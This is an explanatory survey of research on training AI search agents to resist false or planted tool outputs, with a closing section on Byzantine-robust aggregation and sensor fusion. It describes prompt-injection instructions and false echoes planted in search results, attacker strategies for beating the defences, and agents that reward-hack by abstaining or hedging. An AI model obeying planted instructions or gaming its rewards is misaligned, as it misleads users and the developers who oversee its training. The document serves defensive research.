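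A reward can also directly penalize an agent for adopting misleading evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,170 questions that require several facts. For each question, a search tool returned a fixed text that mixed misleading material, such as a wrong summary, outdated information or an instruction aimed at the agent, with the true supporting evidence, so the agent could always find the right answer.

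The agent earned 1 for a complete, correct answer if the output contained no forbidden content, 0 for a harmless failure, and −1 for adopting a false passage, obeying a planted instruction or failing to use the tool. The training algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all attempts earn the same score. One version of the verifier searched for forbidden phrases, and another used a language model as a judge.

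The gains were again small. On 325 new questions, the share of outputs that adopted forbidden content fell from 72.6 percent to 69.2 percent with the phrase-matching verifier and 68.9 percent with the judge. The share with a correct answer and no forbidden content rose from 22.5 percent to 25.5 percent with the verifier and 26.5 percent with the judge. None of these changes remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

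The starting figure of 72.6 percent also doesn't mean the model believed most of the false passages. The test flagged a forbidden phrase anywhere in the agent's last turn, including its reasoning, unless words such as "not" or "false" appeared close by. Most flagged outputs still gave the right answer. The counts below show what training changed.

| Outputs with forbidden content | Before | Phrase matching | Judge |
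|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Wrong or incomplete answer | 33 | 32 | 28 |

With phrase matching, almost all of the improvement came from answers that were right anyway, so the agent mostly learned to stop repeating falsehoods that hadn't misled it. The judge did slightly better, with five fewer outputs that were both contaminated and wrong, but five is a small number out of 325.

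The two studies' results therefore differ less than their summaries suggest. DAPO reduced adoption by three or four points, which is within the range Yang and colleagues found with DPO and GRPO. It had some advantages over their GRPO run: an explicit penalty, true evidence beside every falsehood, and a rule that skipped uninformative groups. Either the penalty or the available evidence could explain why adoption fell under DAPO and rose in two of the GRPO runs. The studies used different models, questions and definitions of adoption, so comparing them can't separate these causes, and the differences may be mostly noise. An experiment that varied only the penalty would be much more informative.

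### Does resistance carry over to new faults?

No developer can include every future fault in training, so domain randomization is most useful if what the agent learns carries over to new faults. ToolRL-DR is the best evidence that some of it does, since its agent handled runtime errors better without having practised on them. In another test, Zhou and colleagues left misleading notes about cost and speed out of training. The agent chose the right tool 23.0 percent of the time when it encountered such notes, up from 18.8 percent after clean training. Including the notes in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3 percent, so a little more than a third of the benefit carried over.

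Carrying recovery skills to a new kind of task seems harder. After training on retail tasks, the *Bench2Robust* agent improved by 2.7 points on faulty airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool use, without notes for those tasks. On telecom tasks, any gain was within the noise. Even training on a specific fault doesn't always help an agent handle it. The DAPO training data included planted instructions, but the agent followed them in 5.8 to 6.5 percent of the relevant tests after training, compared with 5.1 percent before.

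None of these experiments trained an agent on loud faults alone and then tested it on silent ones. There is reason to expect little transfer, because retrying works for many different error messages, whereas silent faults leave different clues. An agent can catch a wrong multiplication result with a rough estimate and a truncated file by counting rows, but it may need a second source to catch a false name in a search result. It could become good at one of these checks without learning when to use the others.

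Attacks are an even harder case. Domain randomization randomly draws faults from a range the developer thought of, so it best prepares an agent for accidents that resemble those faults. An attacker can try many kinds of false tool output and keep whichever the trained agent still believes.

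## Which rewards make checking and abstaining worthwhile?

Practice with false search results helped the agents that Yang, Song and colleagues trained very little. One likely reason is that the reward gave a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. A reward can discourage guessing by scoring a wrong answer lower than an abstention, but only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the penalty.

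### The price of a wrong answer

Yang, Zeng and Li developed a training method, EchoSpec, after measuring how readily search agents give in to echoes. At its core is a reward of 1 for a right answer backed by evidence, 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

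The expected reward for answering is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, only if the agent's chance of being right, p, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 9 percent with λ = 0.1, 50 percent with λ = 1, and 75 percent with λ = 3. An exact-match reward corresponds to λ = 0, so its threshold is zero. Many developers use λ = 1, which, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, fixes the threshold at 50 percent however hard the questions are.

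Penalizing wrong answers also makes checking more worthwhile. In the earlier example of a reliable training tool, each check deducted 0.02 from the reward but added only 0.012 to the expected reward. With a penalty of λ, repairing an error raises the reward from −λ to 1, rather than from 0 to 1, so the gain is multiplied by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, the expected gain is 0.024, which exceeds the deduction.

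### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the penalty λ. Suppose an agent abstains in two of eight attempts at a question, for a reward of 0, and answers wrongly in the other six, for a reward of −λ. The mean reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.433λ. Each abstention is 0.75λ above the mean, so its advantage is 0.75λ / 0.433λ ≈ 1.73. Each wrong answer is 0.25λ below the mean, so its advantage is about −0.58. These advantages are the same for every positive λ, so in this group a penalty of 0.1 discourages wrong answers as strongly as a penalty of 3.

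In a group of two attempts, this sets the threshold at one half. If one attempt answers and the other abstains, the answer's advantage is 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Its average advantage is therefore p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the same thing happens in larger groups once the agent answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. An agent trained with λ = 0.1 then abstains too often, and one trained with λ = 3 guesses too often.

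When Yang, Zeng and Li trained with ordinary GRPO at λ = 0.1, the agent was abstaining on 61 to 79 percent of answerable questions within 50 steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small amount r for abstaining. Subtracting r from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − r turns this into a λ-reward with λ = r/(1 − r). GRPO trains identically on both, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. With r = 0.05, the agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B abstained 99.9 percent of the time.

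That agent hadn't practised searching before reinforcement learning began, so many of its early groups probably contained no right answer. In such groups, GRPO reinforces abstention just as strongly when r is tiny as when it is large. When the agent imitated 5,000 search runs by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, it abstained only 23.9 percent of the time, even with r = 0.2.

EchoSpec avoids the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants that Bay and Yearick analyse, also omits this division. Without it, the advantages in the group with two abstentions are 0.075 and −0.025 at λ = 0.1, and they grow in proportion to λ.

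### How an agent can drift into refusing everything

Even without the division, an agent can learn to abstain too much. If λ = 3 and the agent is right on half of its questions, answering all of them earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, and answering none earns 0. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But if the agent's readiness to answer is shared across questions, penalties on the hard ones can also stop it from answering the easy ones.

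Once the agent rarely answers, it rarely earns the rewards that would teach it to answer again. Che and colleagues show that the usual form of the common penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't prevent this collapse. If the agent answers with probability P, the effects of the reward and the penalty on that choice are both multiplied by P(1 − P), so they disappear as P approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1 towards 0, so the agent appears to be improving.

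Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On 500 questions that the model could usually answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed in its single run, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide with its first word whether to answer or refuse. A search agent that decides after reading evidence may be less vulnerable.

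Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried to keep the agent from abstaining too often by setting the reward separately for each question. They estimated the agent's chance p of answering the question correctly, then rewarded abstention by 1 − p^γ, where a smaller γ encourages the agent to answer. They also lowered this reward whenever the agent abstained more than expected across a batch. An agent that had first practiced searching and was then trained with γ = 0.2 reached a *precision* (the share of its answers that were right) of 66.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent when abstention earned nothing. The share of all questions it answered correctly was slightly lower, at 52.9 percent compared with 55.2 percent.

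The released agent didn't show that caution when Yang, Zeng and Li tested it on questions whose evidence they had removed. With a limit of four searches, it never abstained, and on one of their two test sets about 60 percent of these runs ended with it requesting a fifth. Raising the limit to eight increased abstention to only about half a percent.

### Teaching an agent when to doubt

Rewarding an agent for doubting appropriately requires a verifier that can determine when doubt is appropriate. EchoSpec provides this by changing the collection of Wikipedia passages in five ways, each with a known correct response.

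| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add echoes of the true claim | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage so that it gives another answer | The new answer |
| Remove the passages that support the answer | Abstain |

The true and false echoes again differ only in the answer, so the agent can't do well by always believing or always rejecting repeated claims. It has to look for the primary passage.

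The full reward encourages this in two more ways. A right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the primary passage and 0.25 if it hasn't. Abstaining earns 1 if the researchers have removed the evidence. They used λ = 0.1, so the threshold for answering is 9 percent when the agent has the primary passage and 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1) ≈ 29 percent when it doesn't.

The incentive to abstain is even stronger because the agent can't be sure that the evidence exists. Suppose the agent has not found the primary passage and there is a one-in-five chance that the researchers removed it. Abstaining earns 0.2 on average. Answering earns only 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, even if the agent's answer is certain to be right whenever the passage exists. This reward therefore favours abstention more than one would expect from the low value of λ.

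With eight false echoes in the collection, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the primary passage on 7.1 percent of questions, so reinforcement learning alone would have few successful searches to reward. EchoSpec therefore first trains the agent to imitate demonstrations, a stage called the *warm-start*. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced the demonstrations using a note that listed the Wikipedia articles leading to the answer.

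Yang, Zeng and Li kept a run only if it found the primary passage and gave the right response, or abstained after at least three searches when the passage was missing. The model also could look up a listed article only after finding it through the question or an earlier search result, and it could not mention the note. The agent then imitated 3,582 of these runs without seeing the note. For a question like the one about William Flannery's employer, the demonstrated approach is to look up Flannery, find the name William Randolph Hearst, and then look up Hearst.

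During the 200 steps of reinforcement learning that followed, half of the attempts at each question used the original collection and half used a changed one. The agent also earned a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it rewards searching without changing the threshold for answering.

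### What EchoSpec changed

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. Deference again counts only questions the agent answered correctly with the clean collection. The column for finding the primary passage covers all questions. Precision is measured on seven ordinary question sets without added echoes.

| Training | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 8 echoes | Found primary passage, 8 echoes | Abstained, evidence removed | Precision |
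|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 37.2 |
| λ-reward without warm-start | 45.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 32.5 | 42.4 |
| Warm-start only | 20.8 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 33.1 | 47.0 |
| EchoSpec with λ = 0 | 12.9 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 20.6 | 42.3 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

EchoSpec halved deference at eight echoes. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which deferred on 30.4 and 30.6 percent of questions. EchoSpec also worked with two search engines that the agent hadn't used in training, where Qwen2.5-7B deferred on 29.4 and 25.1 percent of questions.

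The penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on this resistance. Setting λ to zero left deference unchanged, and training with the λ-reward but no warm-start produced an agent that deferred more than the untrained model. The warm-start lowered deference to 47.2 percent, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 28.9 percent. The penalty did raise abstention when the evidence was missing, from 20.6 to 37.6 percent, and precision, from 42.3 to 47.1. The variants without the penalty or the warm-start were each run only once, but these gaps are larger than the variation between runs of the full method.

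The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B produced its own demonstrations, deference at eight echoes was 51.5 percent. Without the search bonus, that version deferred 56.0 percent of the time, a difference that may be due to chance. With demonstrations from the larger model, removing either the bonus or the lower reward for unverified answers did not clearly change deference.

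EchoSpec still found the primary passage on only about a quarter of questions with eight echoes (25.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.5 percent for Llama). When it missed the passage, it often relied on recognising the kind of text it had trained on. Qwen3-32B wrote the echoes for training and for one of the two test sets, and Qwen2.5-7B deferred on 19.0 percent of questions in that set. It deferred on 38.8 percent in the other set, where Phi-4 wrote the echoes. Almost all of this gap came from runs that missed the primary passage. An attacker who writes in an unfamiliar style would therefore probably do better than the average deferral rate of 28.9 percent suggests.

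The abstention results are also weaker than they look. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6 percent of questions when the evidence was missing, but also on 27.8 percent when it was available. That gap of about 10 points is no larger than that of the best untrained models. Llama learned much more, abstaining on 52.5 percent without the evidence and 25.0 percent with it. EchoSpec's abstentions were better targeted on ordinary questions. Search-R1 gave wrong answers to 78 percent of the questions that the Qwen version declined. But EchoSpec answered 34.9 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4 percent for Search-R1, so its caution also lost some right answers.

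EchoSpec needs a known primary source for every training question. Its 3,968 questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that record the passages supporting each answer. For a breaking news story or a disputed product claim, developers may not know which page is the primary source, or whether one exists.

The method also changes which source the agent trusts, but the agent still relies on a single source. In the training runs with an edited primary passage, the agent was rewarded for giving the edited answer. This is useful when an article has been updated, but it also helps an attacker who can alter the article.

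### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach asks the agent to answer every question and state how confident it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) first measured how tools affect the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B. It compared the model's confidence without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools, using only questions that all three versions got wrong.

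On HotpotQA, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 86 percent without tools to 91 percent with search and 97 percent after search training. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 97 percent without tools to 91 percent with a code executor and 89 percent after training. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the results differ because code often fails with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the agent mistakes for evidence.

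The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used different subjects for the two tools, so mathematics rather than code execution could account for some of the difference. A code executor also reduces overconfidence only to the extent that its errors are obvious. An agent that is 89 percent confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

Their method, Calibration Agentic RL, rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, one version of the reward is

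y − w(c − y)²

where w sets the importance of calibration. The squared term is the Brier score, and the best confidence to state is the true probability of being right.

With w = 1, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether right or wrong. An agent that always states its true chance p of being right earns p² on average, so improving from 0 to 20 percent on a hard question adds only 0.04 to its average reward. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was 22.3 percent under this reward, compared with 43.1 percent under Search-R1's ordinary reward. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.528 to 0.091. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The agent seems to have given up on many questions and correctly reported that its answers were probably wrong, which amounts to abstaining.

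With w = 1/3, the same improvement from 0 to 20 percent is worth about 0.15. Accuracy at that weight was 44.5 percent and the calibration error was 0.307. Xuan and colleagues prefer a third reward, which gives a right answer 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) and a wrong one −β₂c². It did slightly better, with 45.5 percent accuracy and an error of 0.303. But if β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the Brier reward with w = β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant that GRPO removes. If they differ, the confidence that maximizes the expected reward is no longer the true probability.

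GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also make forecasts overconfident. Suppose that an event has an 80 percent chance, and that half of the attempts in a group predict it with 80 percent confidence and half with 90 percent. If the event happens, the 90 percent forecasts get a slightly better Brier score. If it doesn't, the 80 percent forecasts do better by a much larger margin, so they score better on average. After GRPO's division, the two margins are the same size. The 90 percent forecasts get an advantage of 1 four times out of five and −1 the rest of the time, so training pushes the agent towards overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias in general. In *AlphaBet* (2026), removing the division improved a forecasting agent's probabilities without significantly changing its accuracy.

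Training an agent to state its confidence has an advantage over training it to abstain, because the developer can choose the threshold for abstaining after training. Che and colleagues recommend this design, provided that correctness carries more weight than calibration. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training only for accuracy and using a separate estimator to withhold answers with low confidence. At the same abstention rate, this method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, which trains abstention with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

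This works only if the agent's confidence falls when the evidence is bad. Xuan and colleagues trained their search agents on ordinary Wikipedia passages, so they learned how reliable answers from that collection usually are. If someone filled the collection with echoes, the same level of confidence could be much too high.

### Rewarding judgments about search results

*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for rating its search results. The agent answers questions about images, and after each search it marks every result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is shown the right answer and rates the same results, and the agent gets a higher reward when its ratings match GPT-5's. GPT-5 also judges the agent's search queries. After training, the agent has to judge the results without GPT-5.

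A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without these rewards for agreement answered 59.9 percent of questions correctly on FVQA and 57.0 percent on InfoSeek, two sets of questions about images. Adding the rewards raised accuracy to 64.2 percent on FVQA and 64.1 percent on InfoSeek. The agent still rated results too favorably. It accepted 58 percent of the 2,557 results that GPT-5 labeled useless, while rejecting only 3 percent of the useful ones.

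The agent found several ways to exploit earlier versions of the reward. When Sathish and colleagues rewarded good queries without discouraging unnecessary searches, it searched on 97.6 percent of FVQA questions. When a language model judged its answers, the agent wrote longer ones that hedged or listed several possibilities. Adding the different rewards together let the agent earn partial credit for a wrong answer.

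The final version multiplies the ratings reward by the score for a correct answer, so the agent gets no reward for good ratings if its answer is wrong. It also cuts most of the reward if the agent searches on a question that the original model answered correctly without tools. This reduces searching, but it discourages the agent from checking its own memory.

An agent has no reason to abstain if the reward for its ratings depends on a correct answer. When every search result is useless, an agent that recognises this and declines to answer gets only the small reward for correct formatting, the same as an agent that accepts the results and answers wrongly. GPT-5's labels also depend on the answer key, so it may mark a web page as useful if the page and the key contain the same error.

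## What do Byzantine-robust aggregation and fault-tolerant sensing require?

EchoSpec trains an agent to look for one primary source and believe it, so anyone who can edit that source can mislead the agent. Engineers who build reliable machines from unreliable parts try not to depend on any single part, so they install several and combine the outputs by a rule that still works when some are wrong. Such rules come from two older fields, the study of computers that must cooperate although some are faulty and the study of sensors. Both fields have exact results about how many faults a rule can tolerate, but these depend on assumptions that web pages and tools may not meet.

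### Generals who must agree

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes faulty computers as traitors in an army. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they received. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. The messages are unsigned, so traitorous lieutenants can misreport the order they received.

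Three generals can't solve this problem if one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to obey a loyal commander, and so must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

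More generally, surviving f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If some method let 3f generals survive f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible.

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has the true order from the commander, the same order from the other loyal lieutenant, and possibly a false one from the traitor, so a majority vote gives the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision. With unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander and a commander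 who signs two different orders is exposed.

The bound of 3f + 1 applies because several loyal parties must reach the same decision. A single reader who collects answers and takes a majority needs only 2f + 1 sources, since f + 1 correct answers outnumber f wrong ones. With 2f sources, the wrong answers could tie with the correct ones.

An agent that queries several tools and answers by itself is usually in the position of the single reader. If several agents query the same tools separately and must then act together, they face the generals' problem again. A faulty calendar could give one agent Monday and another Tuesday, and they might book a flight and a hotel for different days.

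Computers can also agree on something false. If a faulty radar sends them all the same wrong reading, they will agree on it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate input devices for important measurements, as well as several computers.

### Sensors that report a range

A majority vote works if correct sources give identical answers, but two good thermometers usually give slightly different readings. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) has each sensor report an interval, and counts the sensor as correct only if the interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and returns the range between them.

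Suppose three thermometers report 10 ± 2, 12 ± 1 and 11 ± 1 degrees, which give intervals of 8 to 12, 11 to 13 and 10 to 12. If all three are correct, the true temperature lies in all three intervals, so it is between 11 and 12. If one may be wrong, the temperature must lie in at least two of them, so the range widens to 10 to 12.

The algorithm can sometimes identify the faulty sensor. If the third thermometer had reported 14 to 15 and at most one were wrong, the result would be 11 to 12. The third interval doesn't touch that range, so the third thermometer must be faulty. But with readings of 8 to 9, 8 to 12, and 10 to 12, the first and third contradict each other and either could be wrong. The algorithm then returns 8 to 12, which includes values between 9 and 10 that can't be right.

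*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are wrong. Rushby also notes that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump, which could jolt the machinery in a control system. If the readings are 7 to 7.9, 8 to 12, and 10 to 12, the result is 10 to 12. Raising the first reading by 0.1 makes it touch the second at 8, so the result becomes 8 to 12. A later variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump by returning 8 to 12 in both cases.

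A result that contains the true value may still be too wide to be useful. Suppose the true temperature is 11, two good thermometers report 9 to 11 and 11 to 13, and a faulty one reports 0 to 100. Every value from 9 to 13 lies in at least two intervals, so the result is 9 to 13, twice as wide as either good reading. A fourth thermometer that reports 10 to 12 narrows the result to 10 to 12. Marzullo shows that the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval if n is greater than 3f. If any interval wider than a known limit would be detected, 2f + 1 sensors are enough to keep the result within that limit.

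Loud faults, in which a sensor reports its own failure, are much easier to tolerate than silent ones. The system can discard the failed sensors, so one working sensor is enough if every fault is loud. An agent that gets timeouts from four tools can still use the fifth if that tool has no silent fault.

Marzullo's algorithm assumes that one process reads all the sensors. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, is for networks in which each node has a sensor and sends its reading, as an interval, to all the others. A faulty node can then send different readings to different nodes, which is a Byzantine fault. If up to f of the n nodes may be faulty, each node keeps the regions where at least n − f intervals overlap. It then averages the midpoints of those regions, giving more weight to those with more overlapping intervals. The algorithm can tolerate faults in fewer than a third of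 the nodes.

Suppose that the three original thermometers are correct and that a fourth, faulty one sends 13.5 to 15.5 to node A and 9.5 to 11.5 to node B. At node A, at least three intervals overlap only between 11 and 12, so its estimate is 11.5. At node B, three overlap from 10 to 11, four from 11 to 11.5, and three from 11.5 to 12. Its estimate is

(3 × 10.5 + 4 × 11.25 + 3 × 11.75) / 10 ≈ 11.2

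The midpoint of node B's whole range would be 11.0, so the weighting brings the two nodes closer together. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) derives limits on the precision of both algorithms. An agent that answers alone doesn't need this extra step, because it has no other node to stay close to.

### Sources that answer different questions

Sources can be checked against one another even if they measure different things. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) studies a system whose state, such as the position and speed of a machine, has to be worked out from several sensors. An attacker controls up to q of them. Detecting the attack requires that the state can still be worked out after any q sensors are removed, and finding the true state despite the attack requires the same for any 2q sensors.

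Suppose an agent looks up three figures for Iceland: 200,000 men, 190,000 women and 930,000 people in total. Any two determine the third, so the agent can detect one false figure. But it can't tell which one is false, since the total could be wrong, or there could be 740,000 men, or 730,000 women. Then a fourth source reports that there are 10,000 more men than women. Any two of the four figures determine the others, so the agent can correct one error. Changing the total to 390,000 is the only single correction that makes all four figures consistent.

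The number is 2q because q compromised sensors can offset the evidence from q uncompromised ones. Suppose that after some 2q sensors are removed, the rest are consistent with two different states. An attacker who controls q of the removed sensors can make them report what they would report in the false state. The other q report what they should in the true state, and the remaining sensors fit both, so the readings don't show which q sensors the attacker controls.

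If all the sensors measure the same quantity, the condition requires at least one to be left after removing 2q, so there must be at least 2q + 1 sensors, the same number as for a majority vote. When sources report different things, their number alone isn't enough. If ten sources report the number of men and only one reports the number of women, the total still depends on that one source.

Real measurements are also noisy, and a small enough attack looks like noise. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how far such an attack can move the estimate.

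### Why an average can't survive one liar

Robust aggregation in machine learning protects the training process. Developers often divide training among many computers, called workers. Each worker uses its share of the data to calculate a *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. A central server averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

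One Byzantine worker can make this average anything it likes. Suppose that three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for some parameter, and a fourth wants the average to be −5. The four numbers have to add up to −20, so it sends −20.3. In general, a worker that wants the average of n values to be U sends

nU − (sum of the other values)

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same attack works against any weighted sum that gives every worker a nonzero weight.

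The *median*, or middle value, isn't affected by how extreme the false values are. A *trimmed mean* discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both methods, applied to each parameter separately. For the trimmed mean, β must be at least the share of Byzantine workers and less than one half, so the developer needs to know an upper limit on that share. The median has no such setting, but it also fails if half or more of the workers are Byzantine.

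Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean by training a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines. On two of the machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a picture of a 1 was labelled 8. These machines sent plausible gradients, not absurdly large ones. Averaging reached 88.0 percent accuracy without the faulty machines and 76.8 percent with them. With the faulty machines, the median reached 87.2 percent and the trimmed mean reached 86.9 percent.

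Blanchard and colleagues propose *Krum*, which chooses one worker's whole gradient instead of treating each parameter separately. Two colluding workers can defeat the more obvious rule of choosing the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the honest workers again send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile workers send 100 and 25.075. The average of all five values is exactly 25.075. Total squared distance is always smallest at the average, so the rule chooses that hostile value.

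Krum avoids this trick by ignoring distant gradients. With n workers, at most f of them Byzantine, it scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then chooses the gradient with the lowest score. Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so it covers two Byzantine workers only if there are at least seven workers in total. The proof also assumes that the honest gradients are independent samples from the same distribution and that they vary little compared with the size of the true gradient.

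### Hiding among honest disagreement

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a simple example of an attack on the median. Three honest workers again send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. It came from an honest worker and is close to the honest average, but it has the wrong sign, so the server changes the parameter in the wrong direction.

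A trimmed mean does no better here. Removing two values from each end leaves −0.1, the same as the median. Removing one from each end, which is too few to guard against two hostile workers, leaves −2, −0.1 and 0.1, which average about −0.67.

The hostile workers attack Krum by sending small values that are close together. Suppose five honest workers send −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.2, and two hostile workers both send −0.1. With two hostile workers out of seven, Krum uses each value's three nearest neighbours. Each hostile value has a score of 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The best honest value is 0, with a score of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Krum therefore chooses −0.1, which again has the wrong sign.

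This doesn't contradict the proof for Krum, because the honest values in the example vary too much relative to their average for the proof to apply. But Xie and colleagues point out that such conditions are common late in training. As the model approaches its best parameters, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in the workers' estimates remains. In image classification tests with 25 workers, their attacks broke training under the median with 12 hostile workers and under Krum with 11, the most that each method allows.

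No cleverer rule can remove the problem completely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, prove that any robust rule needs n to be greater than 2f, and that its squared error in the worst case is at least

f / (n − 2f)

times the variance of the honest values. With two hostile workers out of five, the worst case is at least twice the variance. With two out of 20, it is at least one eighth. Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring gradients and that many practitioners prefer.

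The damage therefore depends on how much the honest sources disagree, as well as on how many sources are hostile. If all honest sources give the same answer, their variance is zero, and a majority vote recovers that answer as long as most sources are honest. Under that condition, an attacker has little chance of corrupting a date such as 1887 but can distort a sales forecast more easily, because honest forecasts differ and a false one can fall within their range.

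### A known limit on faults

None of these works studies an agent's tool returns, so applying their conditions there is an inference from their assumptions, not a proven result. The table lists how many sources, sensors or generals each task needs if up to f of them are faulty.

| Task | Number needed | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Get an answer when every fault is loud | f + 1 | 2 |
| Detect a silent fault in exact answers | f + 1 | 2 |
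| Correct it by majority vote, with one reader | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Choose a gradient with Krum | 2f + 3 | 5 |
| Get an interval no wider than some correct sensor's | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Agree through unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 |

Every row depends on f, which can't be determined from the answers alone. If three of five sources give the same false answer, the votes look the same as when three honest sources outvote two liars.

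For accidental faults in a fixed set of tools, a developer can estimate f by testing the tools. If each tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three tools will be wrong at once 2.8 percent of the time, and at least three of five will be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. The tests need to cover the kinds of queries the agent will send. Most of the research APIs that Dip and colleagues tested had some silent fault, so most of the tools in a group could be wrong on the same query.

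Testing sources doesn't limit how many are hostile, because an attacker can answer honestly until the test is over. On the open web, there may be no limit. When Yang, Zeng and Li planted echoes, every passage a search returned could be false.

### Failures that sources share

The Byzantine bounds allow faulty members to collude. They depend on how many members are wrong at the same time, whatever the reason. Shared causes are dangerous because they make this number more likely to exceed f. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together.

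Suppose again that each of three tools is wrong 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a cause that affects all three at once. The majority is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, instead of 2.8 percent. Adding more tools with the same weakness cannot bring the error rate below 5 percent.

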